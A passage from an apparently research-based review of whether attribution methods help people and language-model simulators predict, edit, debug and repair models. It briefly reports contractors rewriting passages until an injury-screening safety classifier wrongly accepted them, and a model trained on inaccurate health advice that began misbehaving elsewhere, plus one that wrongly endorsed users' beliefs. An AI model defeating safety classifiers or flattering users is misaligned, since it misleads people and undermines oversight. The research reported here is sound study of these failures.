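Part of the gap may come from how it was measured. The shape of a curve is hard to put into words, and the two researchers who scored the descriptions initially agreed on 86.5% of them. A brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. But some participants may have learned a habit that worked, such as associating a certain look in the highlighted area with class A, without being able to say what the AI did.

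How much that matters depends on what the person needs. Someone who relies on a model every day mainly needs to know what it will do, and Chandrasekaran's workers gained a good deal by learning that their model nearly always answered "no" to questions about rain. An auditor checking whether a lending model uses race needs to know the rule itself, because two models can give the same answers for different reasons, as in Rudin's example of arrest predictions.

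Researchers also use the word "understanding" for abilities that simulation doesn't measure. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviews 32 studies and distinguishes knowing the right answer to the task, knowing what the model will answer, and knowing when the model is wrong. Simulation measures the second. The paper proves that an explanation derived from the model can improve that ability, but can improve the other two only if people bring some intuition about the task, such as the belief that older defendants are less likely to reoffend.

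The house-price study shows how easily the abilities are confused. Röber and colleagues reported that counterfactual explanations with ranges of values improved "model understanding", but the improvement was in guessing a house's true price while seeing both the model's price and the explanation. The same explanations gave no significant advantage when participants had to predict the model's price for a new house.

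Forward simulation may also demand more than a useful explanation can deliver, as Arora and colleagues argued, so people who fail at it may still have learned something. Asking people whether they understand is easier, but it is not a good substitute. Students in Hase and Bansal's experiment rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, and their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next answer right. In the study of curves, 59% of the people with perfect heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 40% of those with 70% heatmaps, a group that predicted the AI's labels barely better than chance.

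## Language models as stand-ins for human test subjects

Detecting small differences between attribution methods takes many human participants. By extrapolation from the group sizes in Baer and colleagues' study of curves, comparing ten methods that differ by three points would take about 4,000 people. Many researchers therefore give the test to a large language model instead. This LLM simulator reads the examples and explanations a participant would have read, then predicts the output of the model under study.

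Testing explanations on language models is much cheaper than testing them on people. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, ran 24,560 experimental settings with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for about $7. But the substitution assumes that the stand-in uses the explanation, learns from it roughly as a person would, and starts with similar knowledge of the task. If any of these assumptions is false, a method could do well with stand-ins and still be useless to people.

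### Students trained on explanations

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used a forerunner of this test, in which a model learns from explanations by training on them. The teacher was a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the student was a second model that learned to copy the teacher's labels. Some students also learned from an attribution, reduced to the 10% of words with the highest scores. Training either pushed the student's attention towards those words or made the student predict which words they were. No student saw highlights during the test. The value of an attribution method is then

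value = A(student trained with explanations) − A(student trained without),

where A is the share of new reviews on which the student gives the teacher's label.

To check that this measure could identify good explanations, the researchers first used words that people had marked as the reasons for their own verdicts. With 600 reviews, these raised a student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, and the benefit shrank as the researchers deleted more of the marks. They also tried a worthless explanation that highlights the first tenth of a positive review and the next tenth of a negative one, so anyone who saw it during the test could tell the answer from the highlight's position. Training with it gave no consistent benefit and cut one student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%.

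Attention weights and Integrated Gradients helped most, and plain gradients and LIME helped least. A BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time without explanations, 91.3% with LIME, 92.6% with Integrated Gradients and 93.9% with attention. The gains were larger for a student with an older, weaker type of network, whose agreement rose from 71.1% to 78.1% with attention. But highlighting random words also raised that student's agreement to 75.8%, so about two-thirds of its gain did not depend on which words were highlighted.

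Pruthi and colleagues then gave a similar task to 30 crowd workers, who studied 40 reviews with highlights and predicted the teacher's labels for 20 without highlights. Workers who had seen LIME's highlights were right 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention and 75% for random words. With such small groups, none of the differences was statistically significant. The results don't support the ranking that the machine students produced, but they also don't show that random highlights are better.

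Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, nevertheless cite the paper as if it had shown that automated simulation correlates strongly with human studies. Their simulators gained up to 7.9 points on F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses, when the explanations paired related phrases from two parts of a text. They left the explanations visible during the test because they reasoned that highlights add no information to the input. The worthless explanation that Pruthi and colleagues invented is a counterexample, because the position of its highlights gives away the label.

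In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) extended the student test to translation. Maps derived from attention again helped most. The students received the maps while translating, and each map had a column for every word of the finished translation. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this setting idealised and use the scores only to compare methods.

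### Attributions against written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) uses one test to compare attributions with the explanations language models write for their own answers. Hong and Roth built 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passages don't answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. Three small open models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, answered the questions. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

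Hong and Roth got the attributions from MExGen, a tool that removes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. They turned its scores into plain statements. When the question was who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, one statement named "Arthur" as the most important token, and another quoted the whole sentence about Arthur Woolf's patent. The table shows the change in the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

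| Explanation shown to the simulator | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its top token | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The same evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's reasons, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

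Any sentence from the passage might help the simulator, whether or not the model relied on it. Hong and Roth tested this for Llama by quoting random sentences, which raised exact matches by 4.5 points on average. Roughly three-quarters of the 16.9-point gain is therefore due to the attribution method's choice of sentence.

Even those 12.5 points may be weak evidence about Llama. Although the paper's description of its method implies that the simulator saw the passage, the prompts in the appendix include the two questions and the first answer but not the passage. If the simulator didn't see the passage, a quoted sentence was its only source of facts. The most influential sentence is usually the one that answers the first question, and the second question may be about the same sentence. A simple search for the sentence that best matches the first question might have worked as well, but Hong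 and Roth did not test this. If the benefit came from facts in the passage, that would also explain why rewording the evidence removed most of it, since a paraphrase leaves out details.

The same doubt applies to step-by-step reasoning. In one case, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the simulator guessed that the model would answer 1890. The model's reasoning about the first question included the fact that the passage covers only an Office of Western Medicine, and with that information the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

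Hong and Roth also showed the simulator one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model. This worked almost as well as showing it the predicted model's own reasoning, which was better by only 0.4 to 5 points for each of the three models. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

The benefit of quoting a sentence also depended on the simulator. With DeepSeek-R1 in place of GPT-5-mini, the gain from quoting for Llama fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. There is no random-sentence control for DeepSeek-R1, so attribution may not account for any of the 3.9 points. When Hong and Roth trained a small student model on the explanations, as Pruthi and colleagues had done, the attributions changed exact matches by between −1.0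 and +0.2 points. Training on step-by-step reasoning added 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

Step-by-step reasoning beats attributions by a wide margin on this test. This is only weak evidence that the reasoning describes how the model works more accurately, because another model's reasoning did nearly as well.

### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In the ConSim protocol, a language model acting as the simulator reads a description of a classification task, studies 20 texts with the classifier's labels, and then labels 20 new texts as it expects the classifier to. It can receive explanations in the first two phases but not in the last. ConSim was designed for concept-based explanations. When the simulator saw the real class names, explanations made no measurable difference, probably because the simulator, GPT-4o-mini, could classify the texts without them. When names such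 as "surgeon" were replaced with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly improved its predictions.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the work in September 2026 with six datasets and four open simulators, and added attributions and written rationales. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

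To reach 0.7, a simulator has to make the same mistake as the classifier on at least 40% of the texts the classifier got wrong, even if it matches the classifier on all the others. Poché and colleagues attribute the score to the simulators' prior knowledge of the task. A text that misleads one model may well mislead another, and some of the "mistakes" could be errors in the dataset's labels.

The problem is clearest with the film reviews. Given only the task description and class names, every simulator agreed with the true labels more than 90% of the time. But the simulators agreed with the classifier about 50% of the time, with or without explanations, because they were judging the reviews and ignoring the classifier. Telling simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

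Explanations made little difference to the simulators' performance. LIME's highlights produced a small, statistically significant gain with one simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The gains with Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 were not significant, and Llama-3.1-8B did significantly worse with the highlights. Concept-based explanations usually added one to three points. Poché and colleagues also compared ten attribution methods with Qwen-3.5-9B. LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was between 0.1 and 0.4 points, and none of the 45 pairwise differences was significant, so the test could not rank the methods. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge was less useful.

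Hiding the class names does not solve the problem, because explanations can leak them. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that only names the predicted class, so that a text labelled "Class_0" comes with the concept "surgeon", and that contains nothing about how the classifier decides. When the simulator could see the real class names, this explanation was no better than none. When the names were hidden, it scored 2.2 points above the best genuine concept method and 13.8 above no explanation, because it told the simulator what "Class_0" meant. Any explanation that mentions hospitals or operations can leak the name in the same way, so part of the gain in the original ConSim experiments may have come from leaks.

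*ALMANACS* (2023), an automated benchmark, tested whether explanations help a language model predict the behaviour of two other language models. On average, attention, Integrated Gradients and two other kinds of explanation did not improve its predictions compared with giving it no explanation. The explanations may have contained nothing useful, or the predicting model may not have used what they contained.

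The simulators that Poché and colleagues tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger simulator might make better use of explanations, but it would also be better at solving the task without them.

### From simulators to people

If an explanation helps a simulator, it contains information that some reader can use. People may be unable to extract that information. The heatmaps in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study, for example, helped a neural network but not people. A simulator can also have every example in its input, whereas people forget. But people who know nothing about a task can't predict a model's answers by solving the task themselves, so explanations could help them where simulators gain nothing.

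Direct comparisons between language models and human participants have had mixed results. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) repeats a user study on counterfactual and causal explanations with language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the study's conclusions, but results varied between models. The ConSim paper cites this as support for its approach, but says there is no proof that people would rank explanation methods in the same order as language models do.

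Work on other kinds of experiment suggests that the size of an effect is harder to reproduce than its direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested language models in place of people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some models showed effects in the same direction as people did, and others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which models answer more accurately than people would. These errors are serious for attribution research, which often tests for gains of a few points.

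Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of dealing with such errors. Researchers can adjust prompts or retrain the model until its answers look human, then treat the two as interchangeable. Or they can collect some human data and use it to correct the simulated results. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected gain = G(simulators, all items) + [G(people, shared items) − G(simulators, shared items)],

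where G is the gain in accuracy from explanations and the shared items are a random sample that people also answer. Suppose simulators gain 10 points over 5,000 items and 12 points on the 200 that people also answered, where people gained 4. The corrected gain is 10 + (4 − 12) = 2 points. Hullman and colleagues write that this approach gives valid estimates under explicit assumptions and can be cheaper than an experiment with people alone. It saves little if simulators and people find different items difficult, because the correction is then as uncertain as a small human study.

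### Controls for an automated test

Automated tests are most useful for screening methods before a human study, and they need more controls than a human study does:

- A no-explanation condition in which the simulator sees the same examples, labels and passages.
- Random highlights of the same length, to separate the method's choice of words from the effect of showing any words.
- A baseline that gives away the label and nothing else. If it wins, the test rewards leaks.
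- An explanation known to be good, such as one that describes a planted rule. If it doesn't help the simulator, a null result for other explanations means little.
- For written reasoning, another model's reasoning about the same question.
- Many items that the model gets wrong, from tasks that the simulator can't easily solve by itself.
- Several simulators, with separate results and effect sizes for each.
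- A group of people who answer a random sample of the same items.

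## Do attributions help people change a model's output?

People may be able to change a model's output even when an explanation hasn't taught them enough to predict it. Arora and colleagues tested both abilities in the same people and, unlike most studies of this question, included a no-explanation control.

### Editing hotel reviews

The experiment had 173 participants from Mechanical Turk in seven groups of about 25. Two groups worked with the logistic regression and five with BERT. Each participant saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they didn't have to remember what they had learned for long. For each review, they first guessed whether the model would classify it as genuine or fake. Then they had three minutes to edit it to make the model less confident in its answer. The task ended early if the model's answer changed.

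The model's answer and confidence updated on the screen after each edit. Participants could rephrase the review or cut details that had nothing to do with the hotel, but they had to keep its account of the stay. For example, they could not add "The staff was unfriendly". They earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each flip.

In the training reviews, the groups with explanations saw highlighted words as soon as they guessed, and the highlights changed as they edited. In the test reviews, the highlights disappeared, but participants could still see the model's live confidence. The control groups never saw highlights but could experiment in the same way. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so they saw how the model responded to about 225 texts.

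Four groups saw explanations of BERT. One saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. For the other two, Arora and colleagues trained a linear surrogate to imitate BERT's answers on 13,700 more reviews from TripAdvisor, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One of these two groups saw highlights based on the surrogate's word weights. The other saw the same highlights plus the 20 words with the largest weights for each class, called global cue words.

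The table gives the results for BERT. The share of correct guesses combines training and test, because participants always guessed before seeing any highlights.

| Explanation in training | Correct guesses | Flipped in training | Flipped in test | Fall in confidence in test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
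| Surrogate weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Surrogate weights and cue words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved guessing, even for the logistic regression, where the highlights showed the model's actual weights. Participants who saw these highlights guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the control group.

People who had seen the cue words flipped BERT's answer on 31.6% of the test reviews by editing them, compared with 12.4% for the control group. With 25 people per group and ten reviews each, that is about 79 flips against 31. The estimated gain was 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). But the same people were no better than the control group at guessing BERT's answers.

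The arithmetic of a linear model shows how this can happen. Its answer depends on the sign of

b + Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ,

where cⱼ is how often word j appears, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. Guessing the answer requires adding up all the terms, some of which favour "fake" and some "genuine". To make "fake" less likely, it's enough to know that one word in the review has a positive weight and to delete it. The live confidence then confirms that the edit worked.

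With Integrated Gradients highlights on the screen, participants flipped the model's prediction on 23.6% of the training reviews, against 15.0% for the control group. The gain almost vanished in the test, when the highlights were no longer shown. The training result is more relevant to users who can always call up the highlights, and the test result to those who must rely on what they learned from them.

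LIME did not help in either phase, but there is no good evidence that it did harm. Its 7.7% in the test was worse than the result with no explanation, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 12.5 points to a gain of 3.7.

Participants did pay attention to LIME. Its top 20% of highlighted words received 57% of first deletions and 67% of first substitutions, compared with about 20% if participants had ignored the highlights. Both shares were higher than with any other explanation. But editing those words reduced BERT's confidence less than editing the words marked by Integrated Gradients or the surrogate. LIME seems to have failed because it highlighted less useful words.

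Arora and colleagues report one result inconsistently. In the text, they write that, in the test, people who had seen the logistic regression's weights reduced its confidence by 3.0 points more than the control group did (p < .05). In their regression table, the difference is 2.9 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.0, and is significant only at p < .1. The effect is small either way, and people who had seen the weights flipped 16.0% of test reviews, compared with 15.0% for the control group.

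The paper also describes the surrogate's weights without the cue words as helping people manipulate BERT in the test, but the interval for flips runs from −0.8 to 15.4 points, which includes zero. Only the group with cue words had a clear gain after the explanations disappeared.

### Why a list may work better than highlights

Highlights can mark only words already in the review. With a blank baseline, a word absent from the review scores zero, so the highlights can suggest deletions but not additions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the surrogate gives "my" a weight of 0.4 and "family" 0.3 towards "fake", and "bathroom" −0.5. Deleting "my" and "family" lowers the total by 0.7, and mentioning the bathroom lowers it by another 0.5. A participant would learn about "bathroom" from the list even if none of the training reviews mentioned one. In the test, 18.2% of the participants' insertions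 contained a cue word.

The list also saves people from having to generalise from individual reviews. Someone who sees highlights on 20 reviews has to notice which words recur and whether they always push the prediction in the same direction. A word's local scores may differ between reviews because BERT's treatment of it depends on context. The surrogate's weights summarise the pattern across thousands of reviews.

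There are also less interesting explanations. Participants worked at home, so they could have copied down the forty words and looked at them during the test. Counting which words are common in the reviews BERT calls fake might also have produced a similar list without an attribution method, because the surrogate was trained only on BERT's answers to ordinary reviews. Arora and colleagues did not include a group with such a list, so Casper's objection to attributions applies here.

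The surrogate's success also depended on the task. Its 88.2% agreement with BERT means the model behaved much like a set of word weights on these reviews. On a task where a word's effect depended heavily on the words around it, no short list of word weights could describe the model well.

In a recent study by Rawshan and colleagues, participants tried to flip a model's answer by changing one attribute. On the more linear wine data, those who had learned from a surrogate's weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for those who had learned from a decision tree's rules. On the mushroom data there was no significant difference. People who had learned the rules made smaller changes, probably because they remembered a threshold and tried to get just past it. Everyone had practised with some explanation, so the study can't show whether learning from the weights was better than having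 no explanation.

The hotel-review experiment covers one task and two models, the larger of which is tiny by current standards. Groups of 25 gave a margin of error of about eight points on each comparison of flips, so the experiment would usually miss a true gain of five points. The regression allows for differences between the sets of reviews shown, but not between individual participants. If it treated each review as a separate observation, the real margins are wider. This probably doesn't matter for the gain from the cue words, which is large, but it could for smaller effects such as the one for Integrated Gradients.

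### Searching for a classifier's failures

Editing can also help developers find and fix a model's mistakes. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that screens sentences a language model writes to continue a story, and is supposed to reject any in which a character gets hurt. Contractors rewrote passages that contained injuries until the classifier wrongly accepted them, and the researchers added those passages to its training data.

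Some contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the largest gradients. When they clicked a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. Contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure without the tool and 13 with it. Against a classifier already trained on earlier failures, they took 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it.

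The confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison, so this is good evidence that people did better at a practical task with the tool. It is much weaker evidence that attributions helped, because nobody tested the highlights without the list of replacements. The list probably contributed more, because it suggests what to write instead, while the size of a gradient shows only which word the score is sensitive to. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that future work should compare the individual tools.

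After the classifier was trained on all the failures, including 4,904 passages from work with the tool, contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes instead of 13 to find a new one. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary text did not fall. People can therefore use such a tool to change a model indirectly, by finding examples for it to learn from, but this took a lot of paid work and didn't eliminate the failures.

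### Removing text from a prompt

A language model's answer can change if software deletes part of the prompt, and nobody has to look at the scores for this to work. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, score each passage of the supplied text with the model's attention weights. A transformer has many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights, and the method combines them:

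scoreᵢ = Σₕ θₕ·Attnₕ(i).

Here Attnₕ(i) is the total weight that head h gives to passage i, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is how much to rely on that head. Averaging the heads equally is unreliable. When the small model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head gave high weights to the three distances in the match report, while two others gave high weights to parts that seemed irrelevant.

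Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the values of θₕ by removing random passages from many prompts, measuring how the probability of the answer changed, and fitting the scores to those changes. They do this only once for each model, so scoring a new prompt takes no further removals. The method therefore needs several times less computation than ones that repeat the experiment for every prompt, with similar accuracy.

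Deleting the passages with lower attribution scores from the prompts improved answers across models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. An algorithm made the deletions, so the result doesn't show that a person who read the scores would write a better prompt. The scores also measure influence on a particular answer. If that answer is wrong, the passage that would have corrected it may have a low score and be among the first deleted.

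*CafGa* (2025) describes a tool for customising attributions for language models. In its evaluation, ten participants, six of them with experience in machine learning, made their own explanations. In a second stage, participants chose the most helpful of three explanations, one made by a person and two by automatic methods. This measured which explanations people preferred, but not what they could do with them.

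### Training against the scores

Developers can also use attributions while training a model. If a person marks features that the model should ignore, such as the word "portable" on a chest x-ray, the training procedure can penalise the model for using them:

loss = prediction error + λ·Σⱼ φⱼ²,

where the sum covers the marked features, φⱼ is the attribution of feature j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

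The penalty applies to a feature's score, which can differ from how much the model depends on the feature. For example, the watermark model with the output 4x − 4x² would receive no penalty, because a complete method gives its full-strength watermark a score of 0. Training could therefore hide a shortcut from the attribution method without removing it.

*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes penalties that don't require anybody to mark features. One of them is the entropy of the scores. For a single prediction this is

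−Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is feature j's share of the total absolute SHAP value. If four features have equal shares, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one feature has the whole share, it is 0. The penalty therefore favours models that rely on few features, and another penalty favours scores that are stable across examples. The paper argues that this reduces overfitting and helps models generalise. But a model that relies entirely on a watermark also has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible penalty, so the method can't replace a person's judgement about which features are legitimate.

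Some penalties use people's judgement about which features are relevant without using attributions. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) analyses five penalties for preventing shortcuts. One of them, EYE, lets a model spread its weight over concepts already known to be relevant and pushes the weights of other features towards zero. It acts on the model's coefficients, so it needs no attribution scores. To find out whether attributions help here, researchers would have to compare the features people mark when they see attributions with those they mark when they don't.

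### Switching off internal features

Much recent work attributes an output to patterns inside the network instead of words or pixels. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few patterns out of thousands. People can often describe a pattern after looking at the inputs that activate it most. Researchers also call these patterns features, so the term "internal features" helps distinguish them from parts of the input.

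The usual score is gradient × input applied inside the network:

Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ,

where aⱼ is the activation of internal feature j and y is the output. It estimates how much the output would fall if somebody set aⱼ to zero. Anyone with access to the network can then check the estimate by switching the feature off and running the model again.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports an early use of attributions to repair a classifier built on a small language model. The classifier had to tell professors' biographies from nurses', but every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse a woman. Before the repair, its answers on balanced data matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time.

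Attribution identified 67 internal features behind the classifier's answers. The researchers inspected each one and switched off the 55 they judged unrelated to profession. The answers then matched the profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy, such as male nurses, rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and further training on the original biased data raised it to 89.0%. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9% on the same measure.

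People's judgement clearly contributed to this repair, and they didn't need any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. But the people judging were the researchers, who had designed the problem. They compared their selection with one that picked 55 features automatically using the balanced data. The automatic version matched their overall accuracy but reached only 62.9% for the group it classified least accurately. They didn't test switching off 55 of the 67 features at random, or asking people to choose internal features without the attribution scores.

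*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned the procedure into a benchmark with a language model as the judge. Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, so judging the features made only a moderate difference to the autoencoders' scores. However, the selection step had already used information about the unwanted signal that a person with a new model might not have.

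#### Choosing what to switch off

Two recent studies compare attribution with other ways of choosing internal features. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (December 2025) studied a model at OpenAI that was trained to give inaccurate health information and had started to misbehave on other topics too. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 internal features whose attribution differed most between the good and bad answers. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between this model and a well-behaved one.

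They then strengthened or weakened each feature while the models wrote new answers, and GPT-5 graded the results. Features chosen by attribution were more likely to change how often the models misbehaved, and their average effect was larger. They also plotted the typical effect of random features. The strongest feature, linked to outrage and provocative political writing, also ranked first in a second case study of a model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs.

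Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that attribution to internal features has an advantage over saliency maps. The same internal feature occurs in many prompts, so they can average its score over all of them to reduce noise, whereas a pixel in the top left corner has no constant meaning across images. Averaging turns the scores for single prompts into a global list of features, which may help for the same reason that the cue words did.

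*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why activations alone are a poor guide to the effect of changing a model's internal quantities. Suppose one such quantity, h₂, is zero on every prompt researchers have examined. The functions F = h₁ and F = h₁ + 5h₂ then agree on all the data, but only the second changes when someone increases h₂. No statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs can distinguish the two functions, but the gradient can.

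In tests on four combinations of model and autoencoder, the gradient score correctly predicted whether switching off an internal feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was an effect. A linear model fitted to the activations was right in 17% to 35%. This is below the 50% expected by chance, presumably because the linear model used only the last token, so it would wrongly predict no change for a feature active only earlier in the prompt. Sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or similar statistics. These results are well controlled, but a large effect is not necessarily a desirable one, and the tests did not require anyone to use the scores.

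#### Experts with sliders

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, did give such scores to people. Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers examined CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with a tool that ranked its internal features by attribution. In one task, written words in a picture caused the wrong label. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards a lower-status one. Participants first saw only the attributions and example images. Then they got a slider for each internal feature, which changed its activation to

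aⱼ′ = aⱼ(1 + m),

so m = −1 switched it off and m = 1 doubled it.

All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, after an average of 2.1 attempts in the first and 1.5 in the second. Seven mostly switched off suspicious features. Six said afterwards that they based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes, which is a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation. Several warned that a fix for one picture might not work on others or might make the model worse in other cases.

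The study can't show that the attributions helped, because every participant had them throughout. One participant fixed the first problem in four attempts without recognising the problem or the feature responsible, so trial and error with the sliders may have been enough. The study could have included a control group with the same sliders but with the internal features in random order. Among these studies from 2025 and 2026, only the one by Rawshan and colleagues shows people doing better in a controlled comparison, and its comparison group saw rules rather than no explanation. Algorithms made all the other gains in controlled comparisons.

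Labarta and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks were too easy to distinguish a good tool from a mediocre one, because the cause of each error was visible in the picture. One participant doubted that the method would add much in such obvious cases and wanted to try it on an error they could not have worked out alone.

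## Do attributions help with debugging and decisions?

In the study by Labarta and colleagues, participants corrected errors that were visible in the picture. Developers need more help with faults that nobody suspects, and the best-known success stories about attributions involve such faults. In each, an accurate model turns out to rely on the wrong part of the input.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

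Researchers call a model that gets the right answer from an irrelevant cue a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to count but was reacting to cues from its questioner. The standard example is a horse classifier whose heatmaps highlighted a photographer's watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, confirmed the finding by editing pictures. The classifier no longer recognised a horse when they cut the watermark out of its picture, and it labelled a sports car a horse when they pasted the watermark in. They also clustered the heatmaps of many pictures, so that an odd pattern shared by several could stand out even if nobody had suspected it.

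Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately gave a classifier a shortcut by training it to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf was in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model before they saw LIME's explanations, and three trusted it afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is better evidence than a single heatmap, but the study had no control group that looked at more predictions for the same amount of time without explanations, and nearly half of the students had already thought of the snow.

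*Chemical and biological language models in molecular design*, a review, describes drug-discovery networks trained on the structures of proteins bound to small molecules to predict how strongly the two bind. Explanation methods and control calculations showed that the networks had largely memorised the small molecules. Researchers had earlier concluded, from the networks' fairly accurate predictions, that they had learned how proteins and molecules interact. Memorisation was enough for reasonable predictions because similar molecules often bind to the same proteins with similar strength.

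All three findings are convincing because the researchers didn't rely on heatmaps alone. They also edited the input, built the shortcut themselves, or ran control calculations. This matters because, as Clark and colleagues found, heatmaps can highlight a watermark almost as strongly for a network that never learned to rely on it as for one that did.

### Faults that nobody pointed out

These cases do not show how often ordinary users would notice a fault. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately built faulty models in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. For one model, they pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The model then classified pictures of sky and forest containing no animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

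They compared the heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. On SSIM, an image-similarity measure on which identical maps score 1, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad scored below 0.08, although they had been the best methods in the retraining test by Hooker and colleagues. All 15 methods did well against a second ideal map, but this was an easier test because that map was partly made from each method's own scores for the same background without an animal.

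The heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, then compared each mislabelled picture's heatmap with its heatmap from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would have little chance of noticing the mistake from the heatmaps.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings for a sound model were 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, respectively.

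With two of the three methods, people became more doubtful about the faulty model, and most participants noticed that the heatmaps did not highlight the part they expected, but some still recommended the model. They rejected the other faulty models more firmly, and usually said this was because the predicted breeds were wrong, not because the heatmaps looked odd. Everybody in the study saw heatmaps, so we can't tell how people would have rated the models from the predictions alone.

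#### When the shortcut is unknown

A follow-up by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added that control group and varied whether people knew what to look for. The networks estimated bone age from hand x-rays, graded knee x-rays, or recognised dog breeds. The planted shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern, and a blurred background, each tied to one class.

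To make sure that a network relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to pictures that the network had put in other classes and measured

spurious score = share of these pictures that the network now assigns to the shortcut's class.

They called a network faulty if the score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

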